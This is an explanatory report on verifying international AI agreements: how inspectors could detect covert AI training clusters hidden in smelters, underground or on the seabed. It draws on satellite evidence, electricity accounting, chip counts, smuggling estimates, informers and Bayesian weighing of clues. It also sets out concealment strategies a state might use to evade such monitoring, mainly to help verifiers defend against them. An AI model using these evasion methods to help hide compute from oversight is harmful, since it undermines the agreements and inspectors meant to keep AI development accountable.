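Building a hall from scratch leaves much clearer evidence than running one. The Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of a planned 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, the same capacity as the hall beside the smelter. The developer, Khazna, announced the project on October 15, 2024, and a free satellite image from the day before showed the outline of the site and disturbed ground. The roof was well advanced by November 2025.

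The images were more reliable than the owner's statements. In April 2025 the owner, Khazna, said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken that month showed unfinished foundations. The steel seems to have been nearly finished only in August. Before a roof goes on, images of the floor may even let an analyst estimate how many rows of racks the hall will hold.

Large American projects are visible for even longer. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* recorded earthworks, building pads and water basins at OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico, due to be finished in 2028. A building's status is less certain once it has a roof. At the Abilene site in March 2026, four buildings were structurally complete and the substation looked finished, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) could not confirm that the buildings were operating.

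An owner who puts the chips in an empty potline building doesn't have to build foundations, a frame or a roof. Some outdoor work would probably remain, because the potline's rectifiers supply direct current at hundreds of thousands of amperes and can't run servers, which need ordinary low-voltage power. The data hall would need about 40 additional transformers of about 2.5 MW each, though the owner could put many of them indoors.

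| Evidence | When a satellite can see it | What weakens it at a host site |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing, foundations and frame | About a year, until the roof is on | Absent if the chips go into an existing building |
| Substation and large transformers | From delivery onward | The factory may already have spare ones, or keep them indoors |
| Buried cables and water pipes | Days or weeks while trenches are open | Factories often dig trenches for repairs |
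| Chillers and cooling towers | From installation onward | Ordinary at steelworks and chip factories |
| Backup generators | From installation onward | A training cluster can do without them |

The size of a substation gives a rough idea of the load it serves. At Colossus 1, a new substation looked about as large as an existing one with a planned capacity of 150 MW, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could supply about the same. The local utility had planned for another 150 MW, which matched the estimate. On a factory site this inference is less reliable, because the new equipment may serve a furnace. In China and the Gulf states, many substations are inside buildings, where an analyst can't count the transformers.

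Any backup diesel generators would be conspicuous, because they stand in regular rows beside the halls. At the ratio NYDIG plans for Massena, a 100 MW site would have about 50. But a training run can restart from a saved copy after a power cut, so a covert cluster needs generators less than a data center with paying customers does. Epoch AI already finds that the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup capacity than their peak load.

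A verifier can look for added permanent equipment by comparing recent satellite images with old ones, which remain on sale. An analyst can compare a factory today with images from three years ago and ask about every new transformer, tower and row of chillers. High-resolution images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each. At $1,000 apiece, two images of each of the 249 smelters in the inventory by Tan and colleagues would cost about $500,000. The verifier could order them before an agreement took effect, without needing permission.

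### Underground and underwater sites

Putting a cluster underground hides the building but not the heat. Cooling the 100 MW hall with air would take 4,100 cubic meters a second, several times what most large mines use for ventilation. A 10 MW cluster would need about 410 cubic meters a second, which a large mine could already be moving. Bigger clusters would probably need water cooling, with a river, a lake or cooling towers at the surface. Excavating a new cavern for the 100 MW hall would produce at least 120,000 cubic meters of rock, though using an existing mine would avoid that. Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies already have geophysical methods for detecting underground construction.

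The sea is a better place to lose heat. Teague and colleagues calculate how much a cluster on the seabed would warm the water above it:

Temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width × depth of mixing)

A 200 MW cluster 100 meters wide would warm the seawater flowing past it by about 0.3°C, assuming a current of 0.17 meters a second and heat mixed through a depth of 10 meters. Sea temperatures vary naturally by at least that much, and coastal currents are usually faster, which would reduce the warming further. A 150 MW cluster in a calm lake could warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4°C, which would be much easier to detect. SatVu's satellites lack the pair of infrared channels that scientists use to measure absolute water temperature, so they would not solve the detection problem at sea.

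Sound would not help much more, because ships and wind farms also hum like underwater transformers, and a listening device would have to be within about 5 to 20 km, often inside the suspect country's waters. Verifiers would have a better chance during construction, because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables such a cluster needs. The repairs that training requires would also keep bringing vessels back to the site.

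A seabed cluster of this size would be far larger than any in operation. A partly submerged data center off Shanghai was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026, while a cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw about 65 times as much. That helps explain why Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and industrial disguises more likely. They see an ordinary-looking industrial building as the easiest option, because equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments and staff can come and go without attracting attention. This is a judgment about engineering obstacles, and no known case exists to test it. They add that sites on land may be easier to detect once they are built.

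## Would chip records and people reveal the cluster anyway?

A covert cluster needs chips wherever its owner builds it, and very few factories can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). A verifier could therefore look for hidden clusters without any electricity data, by counting chips:

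Unlocated chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips located

The remainder limits how large all the hidden clusters could be together.

Koopmanschap and Barten attempt a rough version of this count with Epoch AI's public estimates. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them, and assigned about 1.12 million more to China. The other 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies it could name and unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave on the order of a million chips. They treat this as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

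A chip without a known owner is not necessarily hidden. It may belong to a bank or university that never announced the purchase, or it may be broken, in a warehouse or on its way to a second buyer. The production figure is also an estimate, and if it is 5% too high, a million of the missing chips were never made. Regional energy balances have the same problem, because a small error in a large total can look like theft.

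The limit could also be too low, because it assumes that the known owners are honest. If they secretly moved 1% of their chips, those 157,000 chips would be enough for about three of the 100 MW halls. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in. At the time of Koopmanschap and Barten's count, Epoch AI had identified the sites of only 15% of the world's chips.

The hall beside the smelter would hold 50,000 H100s, or about 0.25% of the 20.2 million. Public estimates are nowhere near accurate enough to rule it out. Inspectors with company records could do much better, because chips are separate objects with serial numbers. Nuclear inspectors can likewise account for fuel rods more accurately than plutonium in solution, because they can count the rods but have to measure the plutonium. A complete list of serial numbers would let a verifier identify which chips were missing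 and who had bought them, although every discarded chip would have to be recorded too.

### What smuggling shows about today's records

Smuggling into China gives some idea of how many chips can evade existing controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

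Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had been diverted or gone missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted that total for false allegations and undetected cases, assuming that investigators had found between 10% and 80% of the smuggling, most likely around 25%. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by how much each might sell. This second method partly follows an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*.

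The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. That agreement is mildly reassuring, but the detection rate is a guess based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it could be too high for smuggling that a government supports. *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia* (Ilie, 2026) relays a report that China's intelligence agency runs a secret campaign to help Chinese companies get advanced chips.

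One of the largest cases of possible chip diversion to China shows how a chip count works on a small scale. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000, mostly newer than the H100, would draw roughly 85 MW before cooling, about enough to fill the 100 MW hall. The gap doesn't prove that those chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

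Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in early December 2026 that the company had broken no trade laws. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary on the testimony, values the restricted chips now in Chinese hands at $10 billion. At the prices in the largest criminal case, $10 billion would buy about 560,000 H100-equivalents, which is close to Epoch AI's median.

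Trade records can expose individual shipments. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, used them to identify 50 shipments that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, enough to buy about 440 H100s. That is less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate, so either the estimate is much too high or the records available to outsiders miss nearly all of the chips.

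Public procurement records can reveal chip purchases, even by a military. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years, and finds that the military is acquiring advanced American chips. But a government that wanted to hide a cluster could buy the chips without publishing a tender.

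Chinese law does not prohibit the sale of smuggled chips, and dealers advertise them. If China joined an AI agreement and declared these chips, a foreign verifier still could not tell from export records whether it had declared them all.

### How much power would the missing chips need?

The table converts these quantities to electrical power at 1 to 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, before cooling. The last column includes cooling and is based on an assumed 50,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents per 100 MW hall, depending on the hardware.

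| Chips | H100-equivalents | Load before cooling | 100 MW halls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled to China, low estimate | 290,000 | 290–440 MW | 3–6 |
| Smuggled to China, median | 660,000 | 660–990 MW | 7–13 |
| Koopmanschap and Barten's rough limit | 1 million | 1,000–1,500 MW | 10–20 |
| Smuggled to China, high estimate | 1.6 million | 1,600–2,400 MW | 16–32 |

A million H100-equivalents in one place would need more power than the 800 MW smelter uses. Few industrial sites could hide such a load, and a verifier with any access to electrical records should notice it. But if the same chips were divided among 20 halls, they would add only about 2,000 MW to the 65,000 to 80,000 MW that China's smelters already use, and each hall would be as hard to detect as the one in the earlier examples.

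Verifiers have to record each chip's type as well as the number of chips. Pilz and colleagues projected in 2025 that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would have 2 million chips and need 9,000 MW, or 4.5 kilowatts per chip. A million missing chips of that kind would draw far more power than a million H100s and make a far more capable cluster.

### A model of a covert Chinese project

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a deal called Plan A, under which the United States and China would put their chips in data centers that both could inspect. The project estimates that if the United States carried out the plan competently and China began diverting chips a year before the deal, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

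The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the project's range would run from 200,000 to 2.8 million. Alexander, who helped with some of the writing, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips through customer records and the power use of large sites. The 1.5% they would miss is slightly above the top of the project's range, so it is better read as a cautious allowance than as the expected result.

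Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, 3% of the world's stock, is about twice the top of that range. Epoch AI includes chips whose disappearance has already led to indictments, while the AI Futures Project counts only chips China could obtain without leaving clear evidence, and assumes better enforcement than today's. If enforcement didn't improve, the range would be too low.

In one version of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents under a hydroelectric dam. H100s would draw 500 to 750 MW before cooling, but chips from 2029 might need only about 240 MW if efficiency keeps improving at its recent rate. A dam would suit an evader because it burns no fuel, has plenty of cooling water, and can vary in annual output with rainfall by more than the cluster uses. But China has only dozens of dams above 1,000 MW, all easy to find in satellite images. Inspectors could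 visit every one and compare the power leaving the generators with the power reaching the grid.

In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a contributor to the scenario wrote that such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. The contributor gave it around a 10% chance of building AI better than the top human experts before 2040 without being detected.

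That forecast depends heavily on algorithms. If they kept improving threefold to sixfold a year and the covert project could use the improvements, a 30-fold shortage of computing would be made up in two to three years:

ln 30 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.9

ln 30 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 3.1

The AI Futures Project expects a much longer delay because its deal would slow research on algorithms and rely mainly on adding chips in monitored data centers. Its critics reply that the deal would also publish whatever researchers still discovered, so the covert project could read it. Nobody has tested either assumption, and the 10% figure should carry much less weight than the estimate of how many chips could go missing.

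### Should verifiers track chips first?

Scher and Thiergart would put most of the effort into tracking chips and their supply chain rather than searching for secret data centers. They expect these to be hard to find, especially once a training run can be distributed across many sites. Chip tracking covers every building the chips go to, whatever its size.

Inspectors could also take counts at several other points in the supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. They think inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data center. If that worked, no new chips could reach a covert cluster, and inspectors would only have to search for chips that existed when the agreement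 began.

Those older chips are the main difficulty, since tracking that starts tomorrow cannot show where a chip went last year. The owner of the hall at the smelter could have filled it before anyone signed an agreement. Starting a register early would help a great deal. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, so a register opened at the start of that year would have covered about two thirds of the stock by the end of it. As long as the stock grows at that rate, each year of delay triples the computing that verifiers have to trace afterward.

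Governments could begin monitoring without a treaty. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the Commerce Department track sales of American chips and that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without other countries' help.

The count should also include parts, because a company that has stockpiled them can keep assembling chips after inspectors arrive at the foundries. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei stockpiled chip dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits, along with high-bandwidth memory, before export controls took effect. China's own foundries leave another gap in the count until China admits inspectors, because foreign suppliers' records are of little use for estimating how many working chips those foundries produce.

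Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that could prove roughly where they are by answering a request with a secret key. Verifiers would not need to enter the building, but anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere. Older chips without this feature would still need a physical check. A chip that stopped answering might be in a covert cluster or might have failed.

### How many people would know?

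A cluster also needs workers. The 100 MW hall would take about 200 people to build, scaled from TeraWulf's construction crew at Hawesville, and perhaps fewer in an existing potline building. It would then need technicians on every shift, because a job on 50,000 H100s would stop about once an hour at the interruption rate of Meta's Llama 3 run. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model lists roughly 200 contributors. Perhaps 300 people would have to know that the site was training AI, allowing for some overlap and for officials and guards. Hundreds of smelter workers would at least notice that part of the plant was closed to them.

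If each of N people has an independent chance p of telling a verifier in a given year, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If 300 people know about the cluster and each has a one in a thousand chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 26% a year. If each person's chance is one in 100,000, the total is 0.3%. The result depends almost entirely on each person's chance, and history suggests that a strict government can keep that very low. The Soviet biological weapons program Biopreparat began in the early 1970s and, by some accounts, employed about 30,000 people at its peak. Western governments did not learn its scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its directors, defected to Britain in 1989.

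When insiders do talk, they can reveal what inspectors and satellites have missed. American inspectors visited Israel's Dimona nuclear complex several times in the 1960s without finding its underground plant for extracting plutonium. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician there, gave a British newspaper photographs of the plant in 1986. Dimona is more like the smelter than a secret plant in a forest is, because everyone knew the site existed but not everything it did. In 1991, information from an Iraqi defector helped UN inspectors look for Iraq's calutrons, and they photographed trucks carrying the equipment away from a site near Falluja.

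Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include protection for whistleblowers. Two would also monitor where AI researchers work. Monitoring researchers has a precedent. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb. But many AI companies now keep their methods secret, so a researcher who stops publishing may only have changed jobs.

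*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important by flooding other channels with false information. Such sources would find less evidence of a smaller cluster, because a thousand H100s fit in a few rows of racks and a handful of trusted technicians could look after them.

Suppliers may be easier to reach than staff because many are outside the suspect country. An Asia Times article on the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker, describes how reporters pieced together the company's supply network from shipping records, contracts and interviews. In the largest smuggling case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion of equipment to a company that, according to the indictment, had nowhere to store or use most of it.

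A seller could run the same check with electricity. Epoch AI puts those servers at about 141,000 H100-equivalents, which would need well over 100 MW. If a customer's data centers have grid connections for only 10 MW, most of the chips must be going somewhere else. A smelter with a large connection would pass that test, but the seller could still ask why an aluminum company wanted AI servers.

Informers can also be wrong or dishonest. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States used his account to argue for invading the country in 2003. A tip about a covert cluster would be most useful if it named a building or a supplier, because inspectors could then check it without trusting the informer.

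## How should separate clues be combined at a suspect site?

A supplier's tip, a high electricity bill and a row of unexplained chillers can each have an innocent explanation. To judge whether they justify an inspection together, a verifier can estimate a likelihood ratio for each one. The ratio compares how often a clue turns up at sites with a covert cluster and at innocent sites:

Likelihood ratio = chance of the clue with a cluster ÷ chance of the clue without one

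A clue with a ratio of 1 is equally common at both kinds of site, so it doesn't help tell them apart. The table gives invented figures for a smelter with three clues against it.

| Clue | Chance with a cluster | Chance without one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High electricity use per tonne | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Unexplained cooling equipment | 60% | 15% | 4 |
| Suspicious purchase of servers | 20% | 2% | 10 |

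The verifier also needs a prior, which is the probability of a cluster before considering the clues. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000. That would be about right if there were a one-in-four chance that one of the 249 smelters in the inventory by Tan and colleagues contained a cluster. As odds, 1 in 1,000 is 1 to 999, and each likelihood ratio multiplies the odds:

(1 ÷ 999) × 5 × 4 × 10 ≈ 0.2

Odds of 0.2 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 17%. If verifiers visited six smelters with evidence like this, they would expect to find one cluster. That is enough to justify a visit, but a government that accused the owners without visiting would be wrong five times out of six. To be 95% sure, it would need more evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 95. Finding a hall full of undeclared server racks would easily provide that.

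Clues that fail to appear also count, and a verifier who records only incriminating results will overestimate the probability of a hidden cluster at every site. If the verifier had looked for unexplained cooling at this smelter and found none, the ratio for cooling would be 40% ÷ 85%, or 0.47, and the probability would be only about 2%.

The answer also depends heavily on the prior. A government convinced that its rival had hidden a cluster in one of the 249 smelters would start with a prior of 1 in 249 for each smelter, and the same three clues would raise it to 45%. A government that started at 1 in 10,000 would reach 2%, so the two could disagree about whether to inspect even if they interpreted every clue the same way. A good count of the world's chips would narrow that gap, because the fewer chips are missing, the lower the prior should be at every site.

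The ratios are uncertain. Verifiers could measure how often the clues appear at ordinary smelters, but nobody has known covert clusters to study, so they would have to guess how often the clues appear at smelters that hide one. Halving all three ratios in the table would lower the probability of a covert cluster to 2%, and doubling them would raise it to 62%.

### When two clues share a cause

*Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper about false positives in science, states that likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the clues are conditionally independent. This means that one clue must not make another more likely, either among innocent smelters or among smelters with a cluster.

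High electricity use and extra cooling may fail this condition. A smelter that has just opened a bigger casting shop uses more electricity per tonne of metal, and the shop needs cooling water. Suppose that 40% of the innocent smelters with high electricity use also have cooling equipment that an outsider can't explain, compared with 15% of innocent smelters in general. If the figure for smelters with a cluster is still 60%, the cooling adds a ratio of only 1.5 once the verifier knows about the electricity:

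(1 ÷ 999) × 5 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 0.075

The probability is now about 7%, so verifiers would have to visit about 14 such smelters to find one cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat power readings and satellite images as independent sources of evidence, and expect the two together to narrow the list of suspects more than either one alone. That is reasonable for an ordinary-looking building with no other reason to use 10 MW, but at a factory, one new production line could explain both the power readings and the images.

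The same mistake is easy to make with documents. Three analysts who study the same satellite image, or two intelligence agencies that rely on the same informer, have only one source of evidence between them. *Phantom Evidence* makes the formal point that further processing cannot add evidence that the original data did not contain. A verifier should therefore record where each clue came from before multiplying any figures together.

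### What do false alarms cost?

Suppose verifiers apply a test with a 5% false-alarm rate to 1,000 factories that have no hidden cluster. The test will flag about 50 of them, so inspecting every flagged site would mean about 50 needless inspections. If one more factory does have a cluster and the test detects it, about 2% of the flagged sites will have one.

The same thing happens with software that looks for AI-written essays. In an example from *Who Wrote This?* (2026), AI wrote 1% of the essays and the detector catches 95% of those. But only about 16% of the essays it flags are AI-written, because there are far more human-written essays to flag by mistake.

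Fifty needless inspections would be a lot by the standards of arms control. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts how the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over a complete ban on nuclear tests in early 1963. The ban would have needed inspections because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. They had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. At seven a year, 50 inspections would take just over seven years. The New START nuclear treaty allowed 18 a year, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements*.

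Verifiers can reduce false alarms by requiring a larger discrepancy before they act, but they will then miss more clusters. The table shows this trade-off for a 30 MW cluster. It uses the 9 MW standard deviation calculated earlier for a smelter compared with its own past output and electricity use, and it assumes that all 1,000 innocent sites are equally predictable.

| False-alarm rate | Needless inspections per 1,000 innocent sites | Chance of detecting a 30 MW cluster |
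|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 95% |
| 1% | 10 | 84% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 60% |

Governments cannot choose between these rows by calculation. Daley argues that scientists can measure detection limits and false-alarm rates, but that governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. Opponents of an agreement can exploit this by treating every imaginable evasion as proof that verification is impossible. Daley also describes a feedback loop in which a government that fears spying limits inspectors' access, the limits leave more doubt, and the doubt leads the other side to demand more access.

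Adding a second test is often a better way to reduce the 50 inspections than setting a stricter threshold. If the second test is independent and also has a 5% false-alarm rate, only two or three innocent sites will fail both. If each test detects a real cluster 95% of the time, the cluster will fail both about 90% of the time. If the tests share a cause of error, as the electricity and cooling clues do, more innocent sites will fail both.

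### How small a cluster can verifiers find?

Researchers disagree about how much to expect from electricity and satellite evidence. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues included energy monitoring among ten verification methods. They compared combining methods to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, so that one slice covers the holes in another. They thought coarse energy readings might reveal only large violations and warned that a government could disguise a data center as another kind of heavy electricity user.

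Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, put less weight on this kind of evidence. They propose six largely independent layers, each of which could verify compliance by itself if it were fully developed:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure the chips' power use and other physical signals
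- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work.

They treat satellite images and inspections of suspect sites only as supplements, because a careful evader could get around them. But they point out that hiding a data center underground or in another kind of facility would probably take more accomplices, any of whom might talk.

Several of the layers are weaker against a hidden cluster than against a declared one. Data taps and power sensors work only on chips the verifier has already found. To cover the others, Baker and colleagues rely on tracking chips from the factory onward and on human sources. Whistleblower programs, interviews and spies all depend on someone in the same small group revealing the secret, so a government that can keep a few hundred people quiet may defeat all three.

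Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also recommend combining imperfect tools. They expect methods that need no cooperation to reveal only the broad outline of a country's activities, such as investment in power infrastructure. They deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, so verifiers would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones.

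Koopmanschap and Barten are the most pessimistic about finding hidden chips, because they do not rule out a concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They acknowledge that their 10 MW limit for satellite detection rests on a single public study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

The 10 MW limit probably doesn't hold at a factory, where cooling towers can look normal. Software that searches satellite images for coal and steel plants already struggles when a plant is surrounded by other industry, and a data hall inside such a plant would be even harder to pick out. Electricity use can provide a separate limit, but it varies widely with the site and the available records.

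| Host site and records | Smallest load that accounting would reliably reveal | Equivalent number of H100s, with cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Arc-furnace steel plant with its own history | 9 MW | 4,500 |
| 800 MW smelter with its own history | 30 MW | 15,000 |
| Smelter with a captive coal plant and no electricity meter | 85 MW | 42,000 |
| 800 MW smelter compared only with other smelters | 130 MW | 65,000 |

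A smaller load can still contribute to a case. Suppose the smelter with a known history uses 15 MW more than expected. With a standard deviation of 9 MW, a reading that high is about four times as likely if the site has a 15 MW cluster as if it has none. That alone would raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 to only 0.4%, but adding an informer's report with a likelihood ratio of 50 would raise it to 17%, the same as in the first example. Combined clues can therefore point to a cluster that accounting alone would miss, if the informer is reliable and did not base the report on the electricity figures.

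Researchers could test the satellite limit better, and fairly cheaply, by giving analysts images of factories, some of which openly contain computers, without telling them which. The bitcoin mine in the old Massena smelter would be an obvious site to include. If the test included 29 such sites and the analysts found them all, the researchers could be about 95% confident that the method detects at least 90% of sites like these. They would also have to count how many ordinary factories the analysts wrongly flagged. Daley recommends that rival governments agree on the threats to test before they negotiate, and that they publish the uncertainty in the results while keeping sensitive methods secret.

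### From suspicion to inspection

Baker describes how nuclear inspectors at the IAEA combine voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies with the IAEA's own limited information, then investigate the sites that look suspicious. They investigate much more often in countries that have accepted the Additional Protocol, because the political bar for a visit is lower there. Baker found no known major failure under the strongest widely used system for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty. But only a few countries are known to have attempted serious violations under those systems, and a successful one might still be secret.

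An AI agreement could use a similar sequence, starting with the checks that disturb an honest owner least.

| Step | What verifiers do at a smelter | What would clear the site |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Compare electricity, metal output and satellite images | Readings that fit the plant's history |
| Data request | Ask for potline readings, a list of transformers and the servers' delivery records | Records that account for the load and the servers |
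| Focused investigation | Order new images, interview staff and install temporary meters | Measurements that agree with the records |
| Challenge inspection | Enter at short notice and trace the unexplained power | A legitimate use for the power, seen in person |

The data request should clear many innocent sites. In the worked example, suppose the owner proves that the cooling serves a new casting shop. If the verifier then disregards the cooling but the electricity and the purchase are still unexplained, the probability falls to 5%. If separate meters show that the casting shop also accounts for the electricity, only the purchase remains unexplained and the probability is 1%.

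The request could also strengthen the case. Suppose the potline readings leave 60 MW unexplained, and that this is 50 times as likely at a site with a cluster as at one without. The new ratio of 50 should replace the old electricity ratio of 5, because both are based on the same excess. With ratios of 1.5 for the cooling and 10 for the purchase, the probability of a cluster rises to 43%.

Baker and colleagues recommend a permanent commission of experts to handle requests for clarification, like those some arms-control treaties have had. They would reserve focused investigations for cases that remain unclear, partly because the cost and disruption of an investigation give an honest country a reason to keep good records. In an emergency, they would let verifiers demand a temporary shutdown of declared AI clusters. Verifiers could hardly demand the same of a whole smelter, because the contents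 of its pots would solidify. They would have to find the cable supplying the suspected hall and ask the owner to disconnect only that.

The whole sequence has to be fast. At full speed, the 50,000 H100s in a 100 MW hall would take about eight months to reach 10^27 FLOP. If verifiers received electricity data daily, gave the owner two weeks to answer and could enter within about five days, as under the chemical weapons treaty, they could interrupt that run. The same hall would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about six hours. An inspection could not prevent that run, but it could still stop the next one. Daley cautions that detecting a violation after someone has trained and copied the model still provides information, but too late to serve as a warning.

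### What would inspectors check on site?

Inspectors would first need to stop the owner from removing the chips. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container large enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. Guards at a smelter suspected of hiding chips would have to check even vans, because a server with eight H100s fits in one.

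Inside, the inspectors could subtract the power used by the potlines, casting shop and other known equipment from the site's total, then trace the cables that carry the rest. They could start with transformers that supply low-voltage power to a building with no obvious need for it. Comparing a building's outside dimensions with those of its rooms could reveal a walled-off space.

The suspicious purchase may be the easiest clue to resolve. The inspectors could ask to see the servers and compare their serial numbers with the seller's records. If the owner says the servers are at the company's headquarters, someone can check there.

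If the inspectors find AI chips, the next step depends on the agreement. Under the draft treaty's 16-chip limit, counting them would be enough to establish a violation. An agreement that limits only the size of training runs would require evidence of how the chips had been used. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors examine the chips' activity logs and records of training, and look for signs of tampering, though they recognize that an owner might falsify the logs.

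A visit that finds nothing is evidence of innocence, but its strength depends on how much the inspectors saw. If they had a 90% chance of finding a cluster, a clean result would reduce the probability of a hidden cluster from 17% to 2%. If managed access let them see only a quarter of the suitable buildings, the probability would fall only to 13%. Inspection reports should therefore list the places inspectors could not enter.

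### What does a refusal prove?

An owner with a covert cluster has a reason to keep inspectors out, but an innocent owner may also refuse them to protect trade or military secrets. Suppose 80% of guilty owners and 20% of innocent ones would refuse an inspection. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability of a covert cluster at the smelter from 17% to 44%. At a military base where 60% of innocent commanders would refuse, a refusal would raise the same 17% only to 21%.

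If an owner refuses an inspection, the alternatives they offer can be more informative than the refusal. An owner worried about trade secrets might let inspectors meter every cable into the disputed building, or let a neutral expert go in and report only whether it contains server racks. Rejecting every alternative would be harder to explain innocently.

A government that blocks a visit after accepting an inspection rule has less of an excuse than one that rejects the rule during negotiations. Teague and colleagues argue that a state would attract significant suspicion if it rejected a treaty clause allowing underwater microphones or regular seabed surveys. That seems too strong for a government that is still negotiating, since fear of espionage was one reason the superpowers argued over inspections in 1963.

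Baker and colleagues note that nuclear agreements can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that an AI agreement could also make refusal a violation in itself. Other governments could then respond without proving that the building contained chips. Daley suggests agreeing on graduated penalties in advance, starting with measures such as inspecting more intensively or suspending access to each other's markets.
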